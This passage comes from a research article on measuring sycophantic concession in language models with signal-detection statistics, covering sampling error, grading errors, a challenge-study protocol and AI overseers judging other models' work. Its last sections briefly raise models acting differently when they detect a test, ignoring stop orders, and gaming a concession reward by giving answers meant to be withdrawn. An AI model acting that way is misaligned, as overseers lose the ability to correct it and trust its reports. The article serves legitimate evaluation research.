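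The reward appears to control two behaviors separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the term for resisting pressure raised the measured shift under pressure from 0.031 to 0.155 but barely changed the separation between texts, which went from 0.42 to 0.41. Removing the term for taking the position of the opposing text cut the separation to 0.24 and barely changed the shift. Some caution is warranted because Mohsin and colleagues print identical results for this trained model on factual and opinion questions.

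However, resisting pressure and following a text are not the same as c and d'. To find out whether the training improves discrimination, researchers would need to include cases where the user is right and the supplied text is wrong, and measure how often the model accepts the user's correction.

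## How many trials, and which errors distort the estimate

Many differences in d' between models, prompts and stages of training are a few tenths. In a study with one or two hundred wrong answers, d' could change by that much with a different sample of questions. A larger sample reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce errors such as those from a grader that misreads replies.

### The sampling error of d'

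In the study by Basta and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna Pro had a d' of 1.72 when users claimed authority. Resampling the questions gave a 95 percent interval from 1.39 to 2.15. A short calculation from H (0.555), F (0.053) and the size of the two sets (about 150 answers each) gives nearly the same interval.

1. A rate p measured on n answers has a variance of p(1 − p) / n. This is 0.555 × 0.445 / 150 = 0.00165 for H, and 0.053 × 0.947 / 150 = 0.000335 for F.
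2. The function z magnifies these errors. A small error in p becomes 1/φ times as large in z(p), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). The height is 0.395 for H and 0.108 for F, so z multiplies errors by 2.5 for H and 9.3 for F.
3. Dividing each variance by the square of its height gives 0.0105 for z(H) and 0.0287 for z(F).
4. The two sets contain different questions, so the variances add up to 0.0392. The square root, 0.20, is the standard error of d'.
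5. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.39, on either side. It runs from 1.34 to 2.11 and is 0.78 wide, against 0.76 for the published one.

We can use the same figures to calculate how many answers a comparison needs. A test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between two models' d' values with that probability requires a standard error of 0.2 / 2.8 = 0.071 for the gap, or a variance of 0.0051. With n right and n wrong answers from each model, each d' has a variance of 150 × 0.0392 / n, or 5.88 / n, and the gap has twice that, 11.76 / n. Setting 11.76 / n equal to 0.0051 gives an n of about 2,300, so the researcher needs about 2,300 right and 2,300 wrong answers from each model.

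With 150 answers per set, the same test reliably detects only gaps of about 0.8 or more. It can separate the GPT-6 models from the Ministral models under claims of authority, but not Luna from Luna Pro. Comparing two conditions on the same questions takes fewer answers, because a question that is unusually easy to concede on tends to affect both. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison takes half as many answers.

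The criterion c is easier to measure than d' because it is half of a sum of the same two z values, which makes its standard error half as large, 0.10 in this example. A study can therefore detect a shift of 0.2 in c with a quarter of the answers it needs to detect the same shift in d'. This means a small gain in d' could have gone undetected in the data behind the finding that instructions mostly change c.

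### Tests of confidence measures on people

The M-ratio divides one estimate by another and so carries the sampling error of both. Most of the evidence on its reliability comes from people. To test how 17 measures respond to corrupted data, Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on a few correct answers and raised it by one point on a few wrong ones. Altering 2 percent of trials reduced meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98 in one dataset. Averaged across the measures, the drop equalled 0.35 standard deviations of a score's chance variation with 50 trials, and 1.04 with 400. So even with 400 trials, chance changes a person's score about as much as altering 2 percent of the ratings does.

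Rahnev also compared scores between hard and easy versions of the same tasks, and before and after recoding the ratings to make people look more or less confident. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change on easier tasks | Change with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |

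Dividing by d' removes nearly all of the very large effect of task ease. Subtracting d' overcorrects, so easier tasks make people look worse.

Reliability depends on whether a researcher compares two halves of the same data or repeats the test on another day. When Rahnev compared odd-numbered with even-numbered trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.42 at 50 trials and 0.86 at 100. The standard formula for doubling the length of a test predicts a rise only to about 0.60, so 100 trials is best treated as a bare minimum. Ranking people by their M-ratio also gives rather different results from one day to another. When the same 70 people returned on different days, the M-ratio's reliability was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for d' with 400 trials.

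Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, reached less favorable conclusions about the M-ratio from a public collection of 145 confidence studies. Among the 1,757 people with at least 400 trials and adequate accuracy, the M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each unit of d', so dividing by d' did not fully remove the effect of performance. Some values were also extreme, with 2.4 percent of people below zero and 4 percent above 1.5. Guggenmos suggests limiting values to between 0 and 1.6 in studies with fewer than 600 trials.

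In Guggenmos's simulations, accuracy mattered as much as the number of trials. With 400 to 600 trials, the correlation between two simulated sessions was about 0.4 when observers got 60 percent of answers right and about 0.8 when they got 80 percent right. Guggenmos therefore recommends at least 400 trials and an accuracy near 80 percent. For the human data, Guggenmos called the measure test-retest reliability but, as Rahnev points out, calculated it by splitting each person's trials in two, so it does not capture changes between days.

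### Which findings carry over to language models

The effect of task ease should carry over to AI models, because it follows from the shape of the evidence curves, regardless of what produces the evidence. AUROC2 already tracked d' closely in Servajean and Servajean's three models. The M-ratio should also be unstable at low accuracy, and mixing easy and hard trials should inflate the scores, a distortion that Guggenmos and Rahnev both describe. This distortion may be worse for models, because benchmark questions usually vary more in difficulty than the dot patterns and letter displays of a perception experiment.

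The low reliability across days in people probably won't carry over to models with fixed weights, which don't change overnight through fatigue, practice or loss of interest. A correlation across people also depends on how much they differ from one another, so even the human reliability figures for a single day do not predict how reliably a study would rank a set of models.

One of Guggenmos's stronger results is harder to apply to AI systems. The M-ratio had a reliability of 0.83 in studies where people gave their answer and confidence in one response, and 0.51 where they gave their confidence afterwards. Guggenmos suggests that people in the second group of studies lose some of the evidence before they rate their confidence. A model can reread the question and its answer, so the delay may not matter.

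Researchers can measure a model's reliability directly by rerunning it on the same questions or testing it on new ones. Rerunning the same questions shows how much the replies vary by chance. The standard error of 0.20 describes how much the score would vary with different questions, and rerunning the same 150 questions will not reduce that part of the error. Reruns are needed even at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, because Basta and colleagues found that the same conversation could still produce different replies.

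The advice to collect 400 trials also needs adjusting for concessions, because at 80 percent accuracy, 400 answers include only 80 errors. With Luna Pro's rates, d' would have a standard error of 0.18, which is much too large to detect a gap of 0.2.

### Rates of zero and one

The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d' has no finite value if a model never concedes a right answer or always concedes a wrong one. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of concessions and 1 to the number of answers. When a simulated user only asked for a recheck, DeepSeek-V3.2 conceded none of its 150 right answers and 12.4 percent of its wrong ones. The correction changes 0 / 150 to 0.5 / 151, or 0.33 percent, which gives a d' of 1.57.

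This value depends a good deal on the sample size. If DeepSeek had conceded none of 1,500 right answers, the corrected rate would have been 0.03 percent and d' about 2.26, even though both observed rates would be unchanged.

Resampling also understates the uncertainty. DeepSeek conceded none of its 150 right answers, so no resample of them can contain a concession, and the published interval for its d', from 1.28 to 1.82, is calculated as if F were known exactly. A model that concedes 2 percent of its right answers would still concede none in 150 about one time in twenty. If DeepSeek's F were 2 percent, its d' would be about 0.9. When a count is zero, a researcher should report the counts and test more right answers. For a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which conceded almost everything, only weaker pressure would produce usable rates.

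For meta-d', the equivalent correction adds a small amount to every cell in the table of counts. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, used 0.25 per cell for a table with two confidence levels. A scale with more levels leaves more cells empty, so the correction affects the result more.

### Too few wrong answers

Strong models make few errors, and screening for consistent answers leaves even fewer. Basta and colleagues gave Luna Pro 1,860 questions. It answered 1,360 correctly every time and gave the same wrong answer every time to only 167. At that rate, they would have to screen about 25,600 questions to collect 2,300 consistent wrong answers.

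Challenging more right answers is an easier way to gain precision, because F contributes nearly three quarters of the variance of d' in the example above. If Basta and colleagues had challenged all 1,360 right answers and the same 150 wrong ones, the standard error would have been 0.12 instead of 0.20. A researcher who used every stable answer could detect a gap of 0.2 between two models like Luna Pro after screening about 9,200 questions.

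Harder questions also produce more errors, but they change which right answers the study includes. Adding them only to the set of wrong answers would inflate d'.

Screening for stability also discards many errors. Luna Pro gave inconsistent answers to 250 questions, more than the 167 it consistently got wrong. DeepSeek gave inconsistent answers to 577 and consistently got 145 wrong. The discarded questions may therefore include a large share of these models' mistakes. A researcher can keep these questions by challenging one stored answer to each and running a matching control without a challenge.

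Strict screening can leave very few examples to analyze. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly, even with the options swapped, and then gave in on under pushback. When the pushback proposed no answer, this left 12 examples for Gemma 2 9B, too few for the planned analysis.

### Repeated questions and pooled models

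Asking the same question under several wordings produces more conversations without adding questions. Suppose a researcher challenges 150 answers four times each. If the model does the same thing all four times, the 600 conversations carry no more information than 150. More generally, m conversations on each of n questions are worth

m × n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between conversations about the same question. With a ρ of 0.5, the 600 conversations are worth 240. Treating them as 600 would make the interval about 37 percent too narrow.

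Basta and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole questions. They drew questions at random with replacement, kept every conversation about each question drawn, recalculated d', and repeated the process 2,000 times. They used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. A comparison of two prompts should use the same questions for both in each resample, so that the interval reflects the pairing.

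When each model has few trials, a hierarchical fit can help. Fleming's HMeta-d assumes each participant's M-ratio comes from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual values. Estimates for participants with little data move toward the group average, while estimates for those with plenty of data change little. The method needs no correction for empty cells.

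Fleming simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was known. The standard methods, which fit each person separately, too often found a difference from the true value when there were fewer than about 200 trials per person. HMeta-d kept these false positives under control with as few as about 50 trials per person.

HMeta-d's central assumption, that subjects are sampled from one population, is less natural for language models. Seven models chosen for their differences are not a random sample, and pulling an unusual model's estimate toward the others may hide the difference under study. It might be better to apply the method within a single model, treating subject areas or wordings as the group. Guggenmos also found that hierarchical M-ratios fell by 0.19 for each unit of d', more than twice as steeply as ordinary ones, and warns against comparing values from separate fits, since each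 depends on its own group's average.

### Confidence ratings on a few round numbers

Models use few of the 101 levels on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

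Such ratings leave most cells of the table empty, so a fit with many levels depends heavily on the correction. A researcher should run a pilot to see which levels a model uses, then merge the rare ones before checking which answers were right. Merging them afterwards would let the researcher pick the grouping that gives the best score.

When the confidence scale was shortened from 0–100 to 0–20, GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Dai and Wang's evidence for the shorter scale is weaker than the evidence for clustering, because the formula they print for meta-d' is z(H) − z(F) for confidence above a single cutoff. This is the type-2 d' that meta-d' was meant to replace, and it varies with the cutoff. Changing the scale changes which ratings fall above the cutoff. With a cutoff at nine tenths of the range, the ratings 91 to 100 count as high on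 the longer scale, but only 19 and 20 do on the shorter one. The paper also computes type-1 d' from confidence in right and wrong answers, the same problem that led Cacioli to withdraw M-ratios for open-ended questions. Comparing AUROC2 between the scales would be more convincing.

### How grading changes the result

A researcher has to label each free-text reply as a hold or a concession, and labeling errors matter most when a concession rate is near zero. Suppose a model concedes 40 percent of its wrong answers and 3 percent of its right ones (false alarms), which gives a d' of 1.63. If the grader mislabels one reply in twenty at random, the measured rates become 41 and 7.7 percent, and d' falls to 1.20. This drop in d' is largest for the model with the fewest false alarms, so even an unbiased grader can narrow the measured gap between a good model and a mediocre one.

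The simplest graders search the reply for the correct answer. They miss concessions such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", where the correct answer, Mars, appears but is rejected. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, this method underestimated the concession rate by about 18 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with a language model that judged each reply's final answer.

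Using a judge to grade answers can introduce other errors. In a pilot for the same study, the program that read the judge's verdicts searched for "correct" first and found it inside "incorrect", so it counted incorrect answers as correct. It reported 190 correct answers and an initial accuracy of 100 percent for a very small model. The researchers noticed the error because this result was impossible. A less extreme error might have gone unnoticed, as when Cacioli's scorer rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences.

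The grading of the first answers also needs checking. Basta and colleagues marked some correct answers as wrong because of formatting differences, so the simulated user urged the model to adopt the answer it had already given. They removed 1,078 such conversations, 5.1 percent of those whose first answer was marked wrong.

A reply can also fit neither category. The model may withdraw its answer without giving another, which is called abandonment in the two-model study and is distinct from a flip to a wrong answer. Llama and Qwen flipped at nearly the same rate, but Llama abandoned its answer in 8.2 percent of cases and Qwen in only 1.4 percent. Merging the two outcomes gives 51.4 percent for Llama and 43.2 percent for Qwen, which makes Llama look generally more yielding even though most of the gap comes from abandonment.

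Merging flips with abandonment can even reverse a comparison. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared simple doubt with emotional appeals on the same questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 37 questions produced a flip only after simple doubt and 15 only after an emotional appeal, an emotional-to-simple ratio of 0.41. Counting abandonment as well raised the ratio to 1.47, so emotional appeals seemed more effective. The reversed result was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but merging hid a clear effect in the other direction.

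Much of this apparent abandonment came from the wording of the messages. Some of the emotional and social messages did not ask the model to reconsider, and models responded to the message instead of the question. For example, some replied that they had no friends when told that their friends disagreed. Depending on the model, replies that responded to the message instead of the question made up between 50 and 99 percent of those first graded as abandonment. They should not count as either keeping the answer or abandoning it.

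Aamir and Bin Adil report a similar discrepancy in Qwen2.5-14B and attribute it to pairing, but pairing cannot explain it. The overall rates for simple and emotional pushback were 18.8 and 19.5 percent (not necessarily in that order), a difference of less than a point, while the paired test found a strong effect. In the paired data, 33 of 339 questions produced a flip only after simple doubt and 10 only after an emotional appeal, so the overall flip rates on those 339 questions must differ by 6.8 points. The two sets of figures must therefore cover different outcomes or different questions. The paper calls the overall rates "destabilisation", which suggests that they include abandonment.

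A genuine withdrawal should count as a concession after a neutral challenge but not after a targeted one. Reporting each outcome separately lets readers apply a different rule.

Using several wordings also guards against mistaking the effect of one sentence for the effect of a type of challenge. In the earlier study, with one sentence for each type, an emotional appeal alone made Llama-3.2-1B flip on 32 questions and simple doubt alone on 8. With five wordings of each, the counts were 30 and 35, so the emotional appeal no longer caused more flips.

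The numerical precision at which a model runs can change a label. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model at two lower precisions, only 88.4 and 89.6 percent of the verdicts matched those at full precision. Unless a study holds precision constant, a small difference between conditions may come from a difference in precision.

### A protocol for a challenge study

1. Decide what difference would matter and register the hypothesis, the outcome categories and the main analysis. Run a pilot, insert its H and F into the formula for the standard error, and calculate how many right and wrong answers the study needs.
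2. Choose questions with reliable answer keys. To fit meta-d', use two options, each correct half the time, and aim for about 80 percent accuracy. Keep difficulty within a narrow range, or collect both right and wrong answers to the same questions.
3. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and numerical precision. Record the provider if someone else runs the model.
4. Ask every question several times in separate conversations and store the answers, including those to questions on which the model wavers. Check the scoring against human judgments, with samples from both the answers marked right and those marked wrong.
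5. Select all the usable wrong answers and at least as many right ones. Take several times as many right answers if the pilot's F was below about 10 percent.
6. Challenge each stored answer in a fresh conversation, using the same set of wordings for right and wrong answers. Ask for reconsideration in every wording. Replay the same answers with a neutral challenge and with an irrelevant remark, which shows how often they change without one.
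7. Sort the replies into five groups: the model holds, adopts the proposed answer, switches to another answer, withdraws without replacing its answer, or responds only to the user's framing. Do not let the grader see which answers were right unless the category requires it.
8. Have at least two people who did not design the study grade a sample from every group. In Aamir and Bin Adil's check of 200 replies, one of the researchers was the only human grader and agreed with the judge on 81 percent. The judge marked 14 replies incorrect that the human marked correct, and made the opposite error 6 times, so it overstated flips.
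9. Publish the counts, then H, F, d' and c. Apply the log-linear correction to every condition, not only to those with a zero. If the responses are graded, add AUROC2 and a plot of z(H) against z(F). Fit meta-d' only to two-option data with at least 400 answers, and give d' beside the M-ratio.
10. Calculate intervals by resampling questions, with all their conversations kept together. Pair the questions when comparing prompts or kinds of pressure. If a count is zero, add an exact interval for that rate.
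11. Repeat the analysis with withdrawals counted as concessions, with unstable questions removed, and with each wording left out in turn. Basta and colleagues did this for replies that partly agreed with the user, and counting them as concessions changed d' by at most 0.09.
12. Run the whole study again on new questions of the same kind. Release the stored answers, replies, grades and code so that others can regrade the conversations without paying to generate them again.

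## What the measures would tell an overseer

An overseer is a person or program that checks a model's work and decides which answers to accept. Once the model has conceded or held an answer, the overseer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. H is the chance that the model concedes when its answer was wrong, and F is the chance that it concedes when its answer was right. To calculate the chance of error from H and F, the overseer also needs to know what share of the challenged answers were wrong before the challenge.

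### How likely a conceded answer is to be wrong

If w is the share of challenged answers that are wrong, then

P(wrong | conceded) = wH / [wH + (1 − w)F]

P(wrong | held) = w(1 − H) / [w(1 − H) + (1 − w)(1 − F)]

When a user who claimed authority challenged GPT-6 Luna Pro's answers, Basta and colleagues measured an H of 0.555 and an F of 0.053. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong and such a user challenged every answer, the model would concede 111 of the wrong ones and 42 of the right ones. A conceded answer would then be wrong with probability 0.72, and a held answer with probability 0.11. When the user instead keeps repeating the proposed answer, H is 0.828 and F is 0.213. At the same error rate, a conceded answer would be wrong with probability 0.49 and a held answer with probability 0.05.

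Luna Pro's d' is 1.72 in both conditions, but its c is 0.73 under claimed authority and −0.07 under repeated insistence. An overseer who knew only d' could not tell whether an answer the model conceded was probably wrong or about as likely to be right as wrong. The table adds three cases, again with 20 percent of answers wrong.

| Model and challenge | Conceded per 1,000 | Wrong if conceded | Wrong if held |
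|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Pro, claimed authority | 153 | 72% | 11% |
| Luna Pro, repeated insistence | 336 | 49% | 5% |
| Luna Pro, request to double-check | 15 | 63% | 19% |
| Ministral 8B, request to double-check | 99 | 68% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed authority | 976 | 20% | 11% |

Llama concedes nearly every time, so its concessions leave the overseer's estimate at 20 percent. The few answers it sticks to look safer, but this is based on only about six conversations.

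For Luna Pro, the better challenge depends on how many answers the overseer can review. When the challenger claims to be an expert, the model concedes 153 answers, most of them wrong, but 89 errors remain among the 847 it keeps. Under insistence it concedes 336, leaving 34 errors among the other 664. An overseer could also use both challenges. If the model would also concede under insistence every answer it concedes to a claimed expert, the answers fall into three groups. Of the 153 it concedes to the expert, 72 percent are wrong, compared with 30 percent of the 183 it concedes only under insistence and 5 percent of the 664 it never concedes.

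To adapt these figures to another error rate, the overseer can multiply the odds that an answer is wrong by H / F to get the odds after a concession. H / F is 10.5 for claimed authority and 3.9 for insistence. About 11 percent of Luna Pro's stable answers were wrong, and at that rate the probabilities after a concession fall to 0.56 and 0.32. Because F is small, sampling error in it matters. The 95 percent interval for F under claimed authority runs from 0.020 to 0.093, which alone means the 0.72 probability could be between 0.60 and 0.87.

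### When the overseer does not know the answer

An overseer would learn less from most audits than these rates suggest. The simulated user proposed the correct answer whenever the model was wrong, and an overseer who could do that would not need the model's reaction.

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can ask the model to double-check. When asked to do this, Luna Pro changed 4.8 percent of its wrong answers and 0.7 percent of its right ones. A change would still be a warning that the original answer may be wrong, but it would happen only 15 times in 1,000 answers. Of the 985 answers the model kept, 19 percent would be wrong, compared with 20 percent of all answers before the check, so the overseer would learn almost nothing about them.

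Ministral 8B discriminated much less well than Luna Pro when users proposed answers, but it did better on this neutral request. It changed 33.3 percent of its wrong answers and 4.0 percent of its right ones, which gives a d' of 1.29, compared with 0.69 for Luna Pro. The intervals overlap, and Ministral's errors probably included easier questions. Still, a ranking of models under targeted challenges may not hold in an audit that uses neutral ones.

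The overseer could instead propose a random alternative, which on a four-option question is correct one time in three when the model is wrong. If Luna Pro accepts a wrong proposal 5.3 percent of the time whether or not its own answer was right, its effective H drops from 0.555 to 0.22, and a conceded answer is wrong with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.72.

On a two-option question, an overseer who doesn't know the answer can still propose the right one whenever the model is wrong, by proposing the option the model didn't choose. Turning an open question into a yes-or-no one could therefore make an audit more informative. The overseer would have to measure H and F again on yes-or-no questions, since most of the published rates come from questions with more options.

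### The best threshold for conceding

The formula for the best criterion, introduced with the test for selective influence, comes from comparing the losses from two errors. Let a be the loss from giving up a right answer, b the loss from refusing a valid correction, and q the probability that the answer is wrong, given the model's evidence.

1. Conceding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × a, and holding has an expected cost of q × b. The model should concede when q / (1 − q) is greater than a / b.
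2. Measure the evidence x from the midpoint between the two curves. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the wrong-answer curve at x is e^(d'x) times as high as the right-answer curve. The odds that the answer is wrong are therefore [w / (1 − w)] × e^(d'x).
3. The threshold lies where these odds equal a / b. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

   c = (1 / d') × ln[((1 − w) / w) × (a / b)]

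With a d' of 1.72 and 20 percent of answers wrong, the best c is 0.81 if refusing a valid correction and yielding to an invalid one are equally bad. It is −0.53 if refusing a valid correction is ten times worse, and 2.14 if yielding to an invalid one is ten times worse. The same model should therefore lean toward deference in the second case and keep almost all of its answers in the third.

If each error counts as one unit of loss, Luna Pro's measured rates give a loss of 131 units per 1,000 answers under claimed authority and 205 under insistence. If refusing a valid correction counts as ten units, the losses are 932 and 514, so the more deferential behavior, which occurs under insistence, becomes the better one.

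The best c also depends on how often the model is wrong. Under plain disagreement, if every stable answer is challenged and both kinds of error are equally bad, Luna Pro's best c would be about 1.3, close to its actual 1.08. Ministral 3B got 53 percent of its stable answers wrong, so its best c would be −0.21. That model should defer somewhat, but its actual c of −0.95 was much too deferential.

Users also choose which answers to dispute. If they mostly challenge wrong ones, w is higher among challenged answers than among all answers, and the model should concede more readily. A developer who trains a model toward one fixed c, including zero, would be choosing the same error rate and the same weight on each kind of error for every user.

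### Obeying an instruction and admitting an error

"Stop, that's wrong" contains an instruction and a claim. A model can stop and still report that it believes its answer was right. Developers have reasons to want both high deference to instructions to stop or change course and high sensitivity in judging claims.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to guide its model development from 2027. The 37-page draft focuses on human control (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's formal framework for model behavior (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its 2025 version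 addressed excessive deference with the rule "Don't be sycophantic" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

The threshold formula does not have a model obey every stop order, even when ignoring a warranted one would be very harmful. Suppose one order in a hundred is warranted, but ignoring a warranted order is a thousand times worse than stopping needlessly. With a d' of 1.72, the best c is −1.34. The model would still ignore 1.4 percent of the warranted orders and 31 percent of the unwarranted ones, because the formula lets it act on its own evidence about whether to stop. A person usually needs the power to stop a model because that evidence may be mistaken. A developer who wants to keep this power would have the model stop every time, and its d' for stop orders would then not affect whether it stops.

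Always agreeing that an answer was wrong has no such benefit, because the overseer would learn almost nothing from the concessions, as with Llama.

A model also has to defer to the right person. In the account-recovery study, a model that obeyed the user's demands would have broken the company's policy. The model needs high sensitivity to whether someone is entitled to give an order, even if it should not second-guess the order itself.

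Existing challenge studies can mix obeying the user with agreeing with the user. Basta and colleagues ended all their scripted challenges, except persistence, with "Please change your answer to" and the proposed answer. A model that changed its answer because the user told it to would count as having conceded, whatever it believed. The persistence challenge used only "No, the answer is" and the proposed answer. Llama conceded at least 99 percent of the time there too, so the explicit request cannot explain all of its concessions. A cleaner test would ask the model to enter the user's answer in a form and to state separately which answer it considers correct. The first response would measure obedience, and only the second would be used to calculate H and F.

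### Models that check other models

Developers also use language models as overseers. The same measures apply if a hit means rejecting flawed work and a false alarm means rejecting correct work. A negative c then means the overseer is biased toward rejecting work.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how such an overseer reacts to a procedural trace, a written account of the steps another model purportedly took. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with several requirements. The recommended restaurant either met all of them or violated exactly one, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed any violation. They saw either no trace, a four-step summary, a check of each requirement, or the same check with an added claim to have verified the requirement at issue. That claim was false when the recommendation was flawed.

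When the reviews did not show which restaurant they described, the detailed trace made the overseers more suspicious, not more gullible. It reduced missed errors from 1.4 percent to zero but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 percent. If 20 percent of recommendations were flawed, the probability that a rejected one was flawed would be 0.39 without a trace and 0.29 with the detailed trace. If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, the detailed trace makes the overseer worse. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with half the work flawed, the overseer would do equally well with and without the detailed trace only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

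They conclude that the criterion moved toward rejection, from −0.94 to −1.59, while d' stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence for a steady d' is weaker. There were no misses among some 285 flawed recommendations, so the value of d' depends on the correction for extreme rates. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would have put it at about 3.3. The task was also too easy to show whether a trace can hide a subtle error.

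About 60 percent of the false alarms included a complaint that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews removed this complaint and lowered false alarms in every model. With more detailed traces, however, false alarms still rose in the three open models and changed little in the two Claude Opus models. Stated confidence would not have helped an organisation catch the worst case, Qwen3-Next-80B, whose confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

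Explanations had the opposite effect on models that judge answers about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge the same answers with and without an explanation. With a plain justification, the models on average rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers, down from 42.4 percent, and 12.6 percent of right answers, down from 23.3 percent. The criterion moved 0.39 toward acceptance, with no clear change in average d'.

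Accuracy fell by less than two points, so it showed little of the damage. Nearly half the answers in that test were right. If 80 percent had been right, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, but also raised accepted errors from 115 to 141 per 1,000 answers. An overseer chosen for its accuracy could therefore accept more errors than the alternative.

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification, and more rhetorical wording did not increase the effect. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On easy questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93 percent of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 percent.

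The two studies differ in so many ways that neither can explain the other's result. Their results may have gone in opposite directions because the explanations differed in how well they seemed to fit the evidence. Cai and colleagues found that an explanation borrowed from a different question pushed all 14 judges toward rejection. The unlabelled restaurant reviews may have had a similar effect, because an overseer could not connect them to the claims in the trace. Whatever the reason, an organisation should measure its overseer's H and F with the kind of explanation the overseer will receive in practice.

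### How people read a model's pushback

A human overseer also has to notice what the model said. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply to a student whose request for search terms or study resources included the false statement. Each reply refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed it before pushing back indirectly, or only affirmed it.

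Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time, and German speakers 43.8 percent. After indirect pushback, both figures were about 29 percent. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings. The Chinese speakers were also more highly educated than the other groups, so language may not explain the difference.

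Length probably contributed, because replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained pushback. Models also mixed pushback with affirmation in 29.4 percent of their replies, usually affirming first.

These readers were not disputing an answer the model had already given, so the percentages do not carry over directly to concessions. But the same problem could arise there, because a grader might correctly record that a model kept its answer while the user believes it agreed. The H and F that matter to a human overseer are the rates at which that person recognises a concession. A study could measure them by showing the replies to people who do not know the grader's labels.

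### Where the estimates stop applying

An overseer who applies one model's H and F to a new subject assumes that they stay the same. The estimates for Luna Pro combine six subjects, each with about 25 right and 25 wrong answers. A separate d' for each subject would have a standard error of roughly 0.5, which is too large to show whether the subjects differ. Among the image judges, the effect of a plain justification varied by subject. It lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.2 points on charts and by 20.9 points on images chosen to provoke false descriptions.

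Estimates based on a model's answers may not predict its actions either. An overseer who barred DeepSeek and Llama from account support because of their concession rates would have excluded two models that never broke the verification policy. An overseer could also wrongly approve a model that defends its answers well but takes unauthorised actions.

The criterion can shift even within the same product. GPT-6 Luna Pro's provider gives it a hidden preamble, which Basta and colleagues estimate at about 1,425 tokens. The provider could rewrite this preamble without telling users, and that could move the criterion just as a change in the visible prompt does. An overseer who relies on published rates should regularly repeat part of the measurement on the system in use.

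A model might also behave differently if it detects a test. Exam questions followed by the same scripted objection differ from most real conversations, and a model that recognised them could hold to its right answers more firmly than it would with a real user. The overseer could make the test harder to recognise by using natural wording and questions from actual use, and could also compare the results with real conversations in which someone later established the right answer.

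A model trained to raise the score may do so in ways that do not help the overseer. For example, a model rewarded for a high d' in the citation condition could learn to accept real titles and reject invented ones without checking the answers. It would then accept a false claim if the user cited a real book for it.

If the reward depended only on how well concessions matched errors, a model could also learn to give some first answers that it could easily recognise as wrong and withdraw them when challenged. H would rise while the model's work got worse, much as Park and colleagues' model stopped answering when they rewarded only the match. A developer who trains on concessions should therefore also reward correct first answers, and keep some subjects and forms of challenge out of training so that an overseer can still test the model on them.
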